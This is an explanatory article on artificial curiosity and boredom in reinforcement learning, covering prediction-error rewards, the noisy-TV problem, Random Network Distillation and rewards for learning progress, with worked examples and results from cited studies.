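# Artificial curiosity and boredom in self-improving learners, and how they avoid solved environments

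## What are artificial curiosity and boredom, and why build them into a machine?

Artificial curiosity is a reward that a learning machine computes for itself when it meets something it cannot yet predict, or when its predictions improve. Boredom is the fading of that reward once a situation holds nothing more to learn, and some designs add a separate signal that pushes the machine elsewhere. Both words refer to quantities in a computation and don't imply that the machine feels anything. Engineers add them mostly because a machine that learns by trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from, and in many environments random trials almost never produce one.

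### Learning from rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner learns by trial and error. The learner observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation. Practice is usually divided into episodes, which start afresh and end at a goal, a failure or a time limit. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

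Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms strengthen the tendency to take an action whenever an improvement follows it. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls today's methods highly effective when the reward is dense, meaning that nearly every step brings an informative score. If the reward is zero everywhere except at a distant goal, the learner has nothing to strengthen until it reaches the goal by accident.

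Suppose a learner must make 20 correct choices in a row to get a reward, each between two options, and a single mistake rules out the reward for that episode. If it chooses at random, its probability of success is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. It needs about a million episodes on average to get its first reward, and there is a 37% chance that it will still have none after that many. With four options at each step, the probability of success falls to about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

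Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, built a test around this arithmetic. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure (worth 1) or a bomb (worth −1), and it opens only if the diver moves right N times in a row. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the reward. Two buttons steer the diver, and which one means "right" varies from cell to cell, so pressing the same button throughout does not work. Random play needs 2^N episodes on average to open the chest, which at N = 50 is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's "quintillion" is a slip). A learner that presses the button for "right" wherever it has found out which one that is, and guesses elsewhere, opens the chest within N episodes, and in (N + 1)/2 on average.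 For a grid of 20, it needs 10.5 episodes on average, while random play needs about a million.

Adding a little randomness to an otherwise sensible policy was the most widely used way to explore when Osband and colleagues wrote, but it does not help here. The small penalties steer the policy to the left, so the learner reaches the chest only through a long run of lucky random moves. An easy reward close to the start can make the problem worse. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes a river with six positions. Staying at the downstream end earns 5 per step, or 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. The upstream end offers a reward of 10,000, but a stroke against the current usually succeeds only 35% of the time, and the learner gets no feedback on the way. A learner that settles for the first reward it finds therefore stays downstream.

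### Surprise in bits

The fast learner in the grid keeps track of which buttons it has tested, an advantage that has little to do with reward. In a larger environment, this is the job of a world model, the part of the learner that predicts what it will observe after an action. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and the observation. If the model predicts a position or an image, a squared difference can measure the error. If it outputs probabilities, the measure is surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened.

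Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2, so it carries 1 bit of surprise. An event the model assigned probability 1 carries none, and one it assigned probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Surprise adds up over independent events, so a particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips carries 20 bits.

Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces one time in ten. For a learner that knows these odds, a six brings 1 bit and any other face brings 3.32 bits. The average is 2.16 bits per throw, which is called the entropy in information theory. A learner that assumes the die is fair gives each face a probability of 1/6, so every throw brings it 2.58 bits. By counting how often each face comes up, it can lower its average to 2.16 bits, but no further.

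The 0.42 bits that counting removes reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove. The remaining 2.16 bits reflect aleatoric uncertainty and form the noise floor, the error that remains no matter how much data the learner sees or how long it trains. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the two terms to the Greek *episteme* (knowledge) and the Latin *alea* (the rolling of dice).

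The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the learner as well as on the world. Anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so uncertainty about the same toss can be aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can find structure in what a poorer one has to treat as noise, so a noise floor is always relative to a particular world model.

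*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two-way split leaves out a case, which is ignorance that no amount of the data now coming in will reduce, but that a single observation of another kind would end. For example, someone who throws one die forever learns nothing about the die in the next room. This matters for a learner that can move about, because "more data" has to include the data it would get by going elsewhere.

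Even the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on how it is defined. A learner might have narrowed its candidates to two models that make opposite predictions with complete certainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, notes that the uncertainty is then at its maximum under a definition based on disagreement, but close to zero under one based on how many models survive. Designers of curious learners have to pick one definition, and the choice affects where the learner goes.

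### Reward from outside and from inside

Extrinsic reward, such as a game score, is set by someone outside the learner. The learner computes intrinsic reward from its own predictions or learning. Belikov adds that this calculation may use only what the learner has observed during its lifetime. Barto finds it hard to draw a strict formal distinction between the two kinds of reward. Even the reward signal for food arises in an animal's own nervous system, so the component that learns from reward always receives it from another component. A policy can learn from either kind with the same algorithm, which is convenient for engineering.

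A common recipe simply adds them up. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

r = r_ext + η × r_int

where η (eta) is a weight that the designer may lower over time. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sliding scale instead, r = λ × r_int + (1 − λ) × r_ext. With λ at 0 the learner works only for the outside reward, and with λ at 1 it works only for the inside one.

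Adding the intrinsic reward changes the task, sometimes greatly. If the loaded die is in a corner of the diver's grid and the learner is rewarded for surprise with η set to 0.1, throwing the die for a 20-step episode earns about 0.1 × 2.16 × 20 = 4.3, more than four times the value of the treasure. The learner can keep earning this in every episode after it has learned all there is to know about the die. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result for a small imaginary machine. At startup the learner can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring, or keep a display running that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the learner already knows. Every policy that maximises discounted surprise picks the display. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement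 Learning* therefore requires a good intrinsic reward to separate the two uncertainties and fade to zero once the learner understands how its surroundings behave.

### From animals to neural networks

Psychologists faced the problem of intrinsic reward well before engineers did. In the 1940s Clark Hull explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and held that whatever reduces a drive acts as a reward. Barto's review lists observations that did not fit this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. The psychologist Robert White saw a problem with adding a "curiosity drive" to Hull's list. If reducing a drive is rewarding,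 then reducing an exploratory drive should be rewarding too, but a reduced exploratory drive looks a lot like boredom.

Daniel Berlyne gave the most detailed account of what triggers curiosity: novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, all of which raise an animal's arousal. He thought animals prefer a moderate level of arousal. As Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) summarise his view in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, people look for information that reduces their uncertainty when arousal is too high, and for stimulation when it is too low.

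An experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise in 1957 shows how such a preference can keep an animal moving. They tested rats one at a time in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look much the same to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, while rats that first preferred the busier loop rarely switched. The pattern held when the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, which made the stripes the more complex option. Dember and Earl proposed that experience makes a stimulus simpler for the animal, so its preference keeps shifting to something slightly more complex. Builders of curious machines would later want something close to this, but they would also need a way to compute the preference, which the explanation does not provide.

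An early program with some form of curiosity, Douglas Lenat's AM (1976), steered its search by hand-written rules for what counted as interesting. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed deriving interest from learning itself. He was then training neural networks in pairs, a controller (the policy) and a model of the environment, and had run into a practical problem. He warned in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) that when both learn at once, the controller may settle into "the same silly actions", and the model then gets no data on what other actions would do. The usual remedy was to act at random for a while. Schmidhuber's alternative, the subject of the conference paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), was to reward the controller for finding situations that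 the model predicted badly. Barto quotes his argument that the mechanism that serves ordinary goals can also serve curiosity and boredom, so "there is no need for devising a separate system".

### The two-part design and its puzzle

Nearly all later designs keep this division of labour. The policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The learner observes the actual result and trains the world model on the difference between the two. It then computes an intrinsic reward from the model's error or improvement, and trains the policy on that reward. Schmidhuber (1991) defines curiosity in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions.

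A curious learner uses its prediction errors both to improve its predictions and to reward its policy. The reward makes it seek out situations it would otherwise meet only by chance. Almost every learning algorithm adjusts itself when a prediction fails, but this alone does not make it curious, and Barto warns against confusing it with surprise as a motive. The definition by Amayuelas and colleagues likewise requires that the expected improvement in predictions influence the choice of actions.

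Using reinforcement learning to maximise the curiosity reward also matters, because it adds up rewards over time. In the diver's grid, a learner that looks only one step ahead for information stops moving right once it has tested the buttons in the first cell, while one that maximises the sum of future rewards will cross 15 familiar cells to reach an untested one.

Boredom then needs no separate mechanism. As the world model learns from its errors in a situation, the errors shrink and the reward shrinks with them, until the policy gets too little reward to keep returning. In Schmidhuber's 1991 description, the controller turns at that point to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable.

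That works as long as such parts exist. In a 20-by-20 version of the grid, the diver can reach 190 cells above the bottom row, and in each of them the learner has one bit to learn, which is which button means "right". A learner that gets one unit of reward per bit of surprise, and that plans every episode through some untested cell, will try everything, including the chest, within about 200 episodes. Random play needs a million episodes to open the chest once. But the learner can never get more reward from the grid than those 190 units, plus one or two for the chest, however long it stays there.

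So a learner that succeeds uses up its own intrinsic reward. If the chest holds treasure, this is what the designer wants, because the intrinsic term drops out of the sum and the policy keeps collecting the treasure. If the chest holds a bomb, or the learner has no outside reward, nothing it can do in the grid earns any more reward. Zero reward, unlike a penalty, gives the policy no more reason to leave than to stay, and it gives no information about where a better environment might be.

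## What happens when a learner is rewarded for its own prediction errors?

In the simplest curious learner, the policy's reward is the world model's prediction error. Schmidhuber's 1990 system worked this way, as did the best-known curious game-playing systems of 2017 and 2018, though the later systems changed what the model had to predict. The method works better than one might expect, largely because most of the environments people have tried it in contain little randomness.

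### The loop of 1990

The 1990 system had two recurrent networks, a policy and a world model. Each fed some of its activity back into itself, which gave it a short-term memory. Schmidhuber proposed adding curiosity to a version in which both networks learned at every time step, the model from its prediction errors and the policy from its reward.

Curiosity took one extra output. As Schmidhuber described it a year later, the world model had a unit that learned to predict the size of the model's own error, and the policy's goal was to push that unit's activity up. Because the unit forecast errors before they occurred, the policy could learn to head for situations where the model was likely to fail. In its simplest form the reward is

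r_t = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖

where s_{t+1} is the next observation, ŝ_{t+1} is the model's prediction of it, and the bars stand for the distance between the two.

Suppose a learner can spend each step on one of two puzzles, and its reward is its model's prediction error. The error starts at 8 on the first puzzle and 6 on the second, each attempt halves it, and the policy always picks the puzzle with the larger current error. The learner receives 8 from the first puzzle, 6 from the second, and then 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, switching each time. However long this continues, the total reward can't exceed 16 from the first puzzle or 12 from the second. The learner behaves as if bored, though the program has no rule about familiarity or switching. A real policy would switch more slowly, since it has to learn from experience that a situation is no longer rewarding.

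Schmidhuber's later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes the arrangement as a minimax game, in which the policy maximises the same error that the model minimises. Unusually, the designer wants the policy to lose. In a learnable environment it does, because each surprising action earns reward only until the model learns its effect. The review also treats generative adversarial networks, the image generators of the 2010s, as a special case in which each episode lasts one step. One network produces an image, and the other predicts whether the image belongs to a given set.

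Suppose the learner also has a third option, a machine with random output on which the model's error stays at 1.2. The policy begins as before and collects rewards of 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. The next attempts at the puzzles would yield rewards of only 1 and 0.75, so the policy switches to the machine permanently, leaving both puzzles half-learned. Schmidhuber pointed out this flaw in 1991, along with a related one: some parts of an environment are learnable but very hard, and a reward for raw error gives the learner no reason to start with the easy parts.

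### Why it works when nothing is random

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give a neat account of when the 1990 reward is the right one. They start from what a designer would presumably like to reward, the total fall in the model's error over everything the learner has visited. The falls in error on one transition (a situation, an action and its result) add up very simply. The drop at the next update, plus the drop at the one after that, and so on to the end of training, equals the error now minus the error at the end. If late improvements count as much as early ones, the whole objective reduces to a reward for each step:

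r_t = (error now) − (error after training)

The second term is the noise floor, which is zero in a deterministic environment that the model can learn completely. The reward there is just the current error, so the 1990 system already rewards its policy for what remains to be learned. In the diver's grid, for example, pressing an untested button brings one bit of surprise and exactly one bit of knowledge.

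Prediction errors can persist even when the environment is deterministic. A small network will still fail to predict a pseudo-random number generator, for example, although its output is fully determined. The 2019 review lists the model's computational limits, along with randomness, as a cause of errors that never go away. Video games suit the method well because most of what they do is repeatable and much of it is simple enough to learn.

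### Predicting only what matters to the learner

When a learner sees its environment as images, a lot of its prediction error comes from things that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of tree leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf appears in the image, so a learner rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would watch the leaves indefinitely. Pathak and colleagues wanted the learner to predict only what it controls and what can affect it (such as a car with another driver), which excludes the leaves.

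Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this with an encoder φ, a network that turns an image s into a short list of numbers called features. An inverse model g looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the learner took:

â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

A forward model f predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

φ̂(s_{t+1}) = f(φ(s_t), a_t)

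r_t = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here η sets the scale of the reward. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps the inverse model identify the action. Moving leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them, and the forward model never has to predict them. The encoder may also discard the other driver's car, even if it is about to hit the learner, because a car that moves regardless of what the learner does may reveal little about the learner's last action.

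Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the game *Doom*, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. The best route from the farthest starting room takes about 350 steps. Neither a learner without curiosity nor one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels ever found the vest from there. With the module, 66% of runs reached a perfect score, presumably two of the three runs. In another test, they started the learner 270 steps from the vest and replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The learner with the module still got a perfect score, while the one predicting pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

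In *Super Mario Bros.*, the learner received no reward from the game but still learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner that dies early sees only the same small part of the game. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and a learner that always falls in gets no sign that anything lies beyond it.

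The policy learned in Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 when used unchanged in Level 3, but only 97.5 after further training there on curiosity alone. The learner could not get past a difficult point and already knew everything leading up to it, so its reward was almost zero, and the policy slowly degenerated as it was updated on that reward. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although here the learner had nothing new within reach to move on to.

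### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year later, some of the same researchers, working with others at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh, tried the idea on a much larger scale. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners purely on prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which the learner controlled both paddles, and two 3D mazes. They used the game scores only to measure the outcome.

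They also compared several feature spaces. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features trained to recover the learner's action, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, led to higher scores than random play in 75% of the Atari games. A network with random weights did so in 70%, which is surprisingly close. Its features stay fixed while the forward model learns to predict them, and Atari screens are simple enough for random features to preserve the important information. The trained features seemed to carry over better to new Mario levels.

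In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious learners did not even beat random play, but some of their behaviour was impressive. With 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel, the learner discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, every hit makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so a learner that seeks errors also scores points. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works partly because designers lay out games so that novelty leads the player forward. I expect this makes games a favourable test. In ordinary Pong, where seeking novelty does not always raise the score, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the learner was maximising bounces of the ball.

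The signal that an episode has ended was also a hidden source of help in the experiment. Prediction error is never negative, so if the reward stops when the player dies, a policy that lives longer tends to collect more, whether or not it explores. Burda and colleagues note that a constant reward of 1 per step for staying alive is enough for a high score in some games, including *Breakout*. They therefore removed the signal, so that death counted as an ordinary transition and the learner went on collecting reward in the next game.

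The learners mostly avoided dying anyway, because death took them back to the start of the game, which the model could already predict well. According to the news site Quartz, however, they sometimes died on purpose, which brought up the Game Over screen. Both can happen because the reward for dying depends on how well the model predicts the screens that follow.

### The television and the remote control

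The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. A screen full of static changes unpredictably with every frame, so a learner rewarded for prediction error should stay in front of it forever. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Without the television, a learner with only that reward never found it, while a learner that was also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the learner an action that switched it to a random channel.

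The television slowed learning drastically, both with random features and with features trained to recover the action. Some learners eventually reached the goal consistently if training went on long enough. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that a learner left the television only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on TV.

As with the loaded die, if the reward is surprise in bits, a television that picks among 32 equally likely channels gives a reward of 5 bits per press, however good the world model is. Rooms and corridors give less reward with every visit because the model learns to predict them.

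The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features ignored white noise in the *Doom* maze but not the television here, because the learner controls the television with a remote. The white noise changed in the same way whatever the learner did, so it contained no clue to the action, and the encoder could drop it. A change of channel, however, is strong evidence that the learner has just pressed the button. To use that evidence, the inverse model has to detect that the picture before differs from the picture after, so the features must carry some information about which picture is showing. The next picture is random, so the forward model can't predict those features. Random features don't help either, since a fixed network that takes in the whole image can't learn to leave the screen out.

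Filtering out what the learner cannot influence removes distractions such as leaves and static, but it fails once the learner can trigger the randomness itself. To filter out randomness the learner controls, an encoder would need to recognise randomness, and training it to recover actions does not teach it to do so. Burda and colleagues add that prediction errors can last just as long in an environment that is not truly random if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too small or information about the situation is missing.

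They saw no such capture in the games themselves. Within months, though, a follow-up by several of the same people, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), reported it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its rare rewards. The experiments used "sticky actions", a common practice in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. A learner rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because the doorway acted as an unintended noisy TV. Near the boundary, one more step might or might not carry the learner across, so the model could not predict which of two very different screens would come next.

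### Predicting a random network

The remedy in the same paper, Random Network Distillation, was to give the learner a prediction problem without any randomness in it. A network f with random, frozen weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the observations the learner collects and tries to reproduce those numbers. The reward is its error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

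The same screen always has the same correct answer, so a random transition no longer creates error by itself. Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error: too little data on similar cases, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Their design removes the second, and the third if f̂ is large enough to imitate f.

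The remaining error is a rough measure of how often the learner has seen something similar. To check this, they trained f̂ on mixtures of handwritten zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit a mixture contained, the lower the error on new examples of that digit. With standard training, f̂ did not learn to copy f perfectly on every possible input, which would have ended the reward everywhere at once.

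They combined this reward with the game score and estimated the future value of each separately. The curiosity estimate includes rewards from after a game ends, so a risky jump towards a new room still looks worthwhile. The score estimate stops at the end of the game, because otherwise a learner could grab an easy reward near the start, die deliberately, and repeat this forever.

The table gives the average final scores on six games with rare rewards. The "next-screen error" learner predicts the random features of the next screen from the current screen and action, with the rest of the method unchanged.

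| Game | Random Network Distillation | Next-screen error | No curiosity | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

As far as Burda and colleagues knew, this was the first time a method had beaten the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state. Their best learner often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One longer run visited all 24, finished the level once and scored 17,500. Even without the game score as a reward, learners consistently found more than half of the rooms. The next-screen learner did far worse on this game than a learner with no curiosity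 at all, so a badly chosen curiosity reward can be worse than none. Results in the other rows are more mixed, and none of the methods worked on *Pitfall!*.

The method has trouble with plans whose rewards come late. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors and four keys, each of which can open any one door. The way out lies behind two locked doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the curiosity reward for holding back was too small to compensate, so the learner rarely found the right strategy. Once it had collected every point it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the prediction error stays high in such dangerous moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the training data.

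According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the results of Random Network Distillation also depend on a suitable choice of initial random weights, and its reward disappears over time as f̂ learns to generalise. Later systems scored higher, including *BYOL-Explore* (2022), which outperformed both Random Network Distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on the ten hardest Atari games for exploration.

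Random Network Distillation would handle the television in the maze fairly well. Once f̂ has learned the right output for each of the 32 channels, the reward fades, even if the channels appear in random order. Static is harder because every frame is new to f̂, so the reward lasts until f̂ can imitate f on static in general. However, the reward doesn't measure how well the learner understands its environment, because f̂ learns an arbitrary function of the screen and nothing about what any action does. A room can therefore become boring before the learner knows how anything in it works.

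Schmidhuber's own remedy from 1991 was to reward improvement in the learner's predictions of its environment. Pathak and colleagues rejected this because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea, using a second network to estimate the world model's past error.

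## Does rewarding learning progress free a learner from noise?

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy rewards the policy for improvements in the world model's predictions, so an outcome that practice cannot make more predictable should produce no reward. This holds mathematically for an ideal learner, but a real learner has to detect small improvements among randomly fluctuating errors. Much of the later work has focused on measuring those improvements.

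### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber saw two ways to waste training time: exploring parts of the world that the model already predicts well, and exploring parts where it has little prospect of getting better. To avoid both, he gave the job of the 1990 error-predicting unit to a separate "confidence module". It can learn the probability that a prediction fails or the size of the expected error, either for the whole observation or for each of its components. At every step the learner acts, trains the world model on the result, and trains the confidence module on the model's error. The reward is

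r = r_ext + (expected error before this training − expected error after it)

Both expected errors come from the confidence module and refer to the situation just visited. If the expected error rises, the term in brackets is negative.

A world model that has learned to give each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 is off by 0.5 on every flip. Once the confidence module has learned to predict this error, its output stops changing and the learner earns no reward from the coin, even though the error hasn't shrunk. Schmidhuber also sketched a version that predicts how training will change the model's output. Random outcomes push the output sometimes up and sometimes down, so the expected change is close to zero.

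He tested the system in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were predictable and others random. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the learner soon found the states where its model could improve and concentrated on them. The tenfold figure is a maximum, so the typical gain is unclear. A learner can also visit each of 100 states many times, which makes progress much easier to detect than in a large world.

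### Three rooms

A small example with three rooms shows how the two rewards differ. The first room has a lamp that is either always on or always off. The second has a coin that the learner knows is fair. The third has a light that flashes red or green in a cycle that repeats every four flashes, and the learner at first considers all 16 possible cycles equally likely. On each visit, the learner sees the lamp, one coin flip or one flash, depending on the room.

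Progress here means the fall in surprise about an observation once the learner has updated its model on it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes this as

r = log p(observation, after the update) − log p(observation, before the update)

and shows that a model which learns only from its input, with its weights fixed, cannot in general supply this quantity through its prediction errors. The table gives surprise and progress in bits.

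| Visit | Lamp: surprise | Lamp: progress | Coin: surprise | Coin: progress | Pattern: surprise | Pattern: progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and later | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 100 visits to each room, a reward for surprise totals 1 for the lamp, 4 for the pattern and 100 for the coin. A reward for progress totals 1, 4 and 0. The learner rewarded for surprise ends up flipping the coin, while the one rewarded for progress looks at the lamp once, watches one full cycle of the pattern, and then has no reason to prefer any room.

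Knowing what kind of thing each room contained helped the learner a lot. During the first four visits, the coin and the pattern were equally surprising, and the learner could not have told them apart from the results alone.

### Surprise as information plus noise

Suppose the learner enters an unmarked room where a light flashes red or green. It gives equal odds to a fair coin controlling the light and to a repeating cycle of four. To find out how much of its surprise will be useful, write θ for the unknown rules and y for the next observation. The learner's prediction p(y) is the average of p(y|θ) over all the rules it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. For any θ and y,

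−log p(y) = log [p(y|θ) / p(y)] − log p(y|θ)

because the two terms containing p(y|θ) cancel. Now average both sides over the rules and observations the learner considers possible. The left side becomes its expected surprise. The last term becomes the surprise that would remain for someone who already knew the rules, which is the entropy of the noise. For the middle term, Bayes' rule gives p(y|θ)/p(y) = p(θ|y)/p(θ), so its average is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the rules. This is the information gain. The result is

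expected surprise = information gain + expected entropy of the noise

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* derives the same identity with the noise term moved to the other side and uses the information gain as the intrinsic reward.

In the unmarked room, each of the first four flashes has an expected surprise of 1 bit. Half of this is noise, since a coin would contribute 1 bit and a cycle none. The other half is information, because the learner may be finding out which cycle it is watching.

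The fifth flash is different because a cycle must repeat the first colour, while a coin does so half the time. The learner therefore expects a repeat with probability 3/4. Its expected surprise is 0.811 bits, of which 0.5 is noise and 0.311 is information. Bayes' rule also gives 0.311 bits of information. A repeat lowers the probability of the coin from 1/2 to 1/3 and anything else raises it to 1, so the learner's average uncertainty about whether it is watching a coin or a cycle falls from 1 bit to 0.689.

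At the start, the learner lacks 3 bits of information about the light: one for whether it follows a coin or a cycle, and an average of two for identifying the cycle, since there is a 50% chance of needing four. The expected information gains over all future flashes therefore cannot add up to more than 3 bits.

Belikov defines learning progress in almost the same way, as the change a new observation makes to the learner's beliefs about its model, and treats the improvement in prediction error as a simple approximation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, if the true rules are among those the learner considers possible. The paper also shows why the subtraction matters most when noise is uneven. In a simple curve-fitting task with one very noisy stretch, the predictions' total uncertainty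 peaked in that stretch despite plentiful data, while the information gain stayed low.

Even when information gain is calculated exactly, the experience that reveals the most about the rules is not always the most useful. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment in which policies that maximise certain information-gain objectives collect experience that is a poorer substitute for what other policies would have seen.

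### Several models that disagree

Exact information gain is expensive for a neural network, because the learner would have to update its beliefs about every weight after every step. It also learns the gain from an observation only afterwards, which is too late for planning. A cheaper approach trains a handful of world models from different random starting weights and treats them as a sample of the possible rules. The identity then becomes

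information gain ≈ entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose ten models each predict an outcome with two possibilities. For a familiar fair coin, every model gives 50%, so the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 1 bit, and the difference is zero. For an untested button in the diver's grid, suppose five models give a 100% probability that it means left and five give a 100% probability that it means right. The average prediction is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the individual predictions have no entropy, so the difference is 1 bit. A single model that gives 50% in both cases could not distinguish them. The learner can also compute disagreement before it acts, so it can plan a route to places where the models disagree.

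*CIG* (2026) applies the idea to a whole planned path. Its reward for each step accounts for stored experience and the earlier steps on the path, so the learner doesn't collect the full reward twice for the same information. In tests on twelve tasks, with and without random distractors, it was the only method in the top group on every task.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that disagreement between models can fail to measure their ignorance in two ways. If training forces all the models towards the same prediction, they agree even where the data leave the answer uncertain. If it doesn't, they disagree because of their random starting weights, and the amount of disagreement depends on how large those weights were.

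Recent tests of world models show similar problems. According to *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which examines a published world model for robots, even independently trained models were overconfident by a factor of 5.2 when predicting 100 steps ahead. Their error bands contained the true value 15% of the time, compared with 68% for well-calibrated bands.

A curious learner can tolerate disagreement that misstates the size of its errors, since it mostly needs to know where its ignorance is greatest. But *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) finds that disagreement can also rank situations wrongly. The correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.68 in situations like those a trained policy visits, but 0.03 under random behaviour. That is a serious weakness for exploration, which requires the learner to leave familiar situations.

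### Comparing errors before and after

The obvious way to measure progress with a single world model is to take the error on an observation before training on it and subtract the error afterwards. This measure fails in the coin room. Suppose the model stores only the probability of heads and moves it a tenth of the way towards each result. If the probability starts at 0.5 and the coin lands heads, it rises to 0.55. The error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which counts as progress of 0.05, but the model can't predict the next flip any better.

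With a fixed step size this happens on every flip, and the measured progress is exactly a tenth of the error, so the learner is again rewarded for raw error, only on a smaller scale. The 1991 confidence module avoids this because it estimates the usual error in a situation. Once that estimate is right, lucky and unlucky flips move it in opposite directions and the rewards cancel.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) made a related objection in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. They argued that comparing a learner's error before and after a single experience is sensitive to chance, and fails if the learner memorises each example at once. They also objected to comparing the current error with the error a moment ago. A robot that switches from gripping objects, which it predicts badly, to watching a wall, which it predicts well, lowers its error without learning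 anything. Rewarding such drops teaches the robot to keep switching between the two activities.

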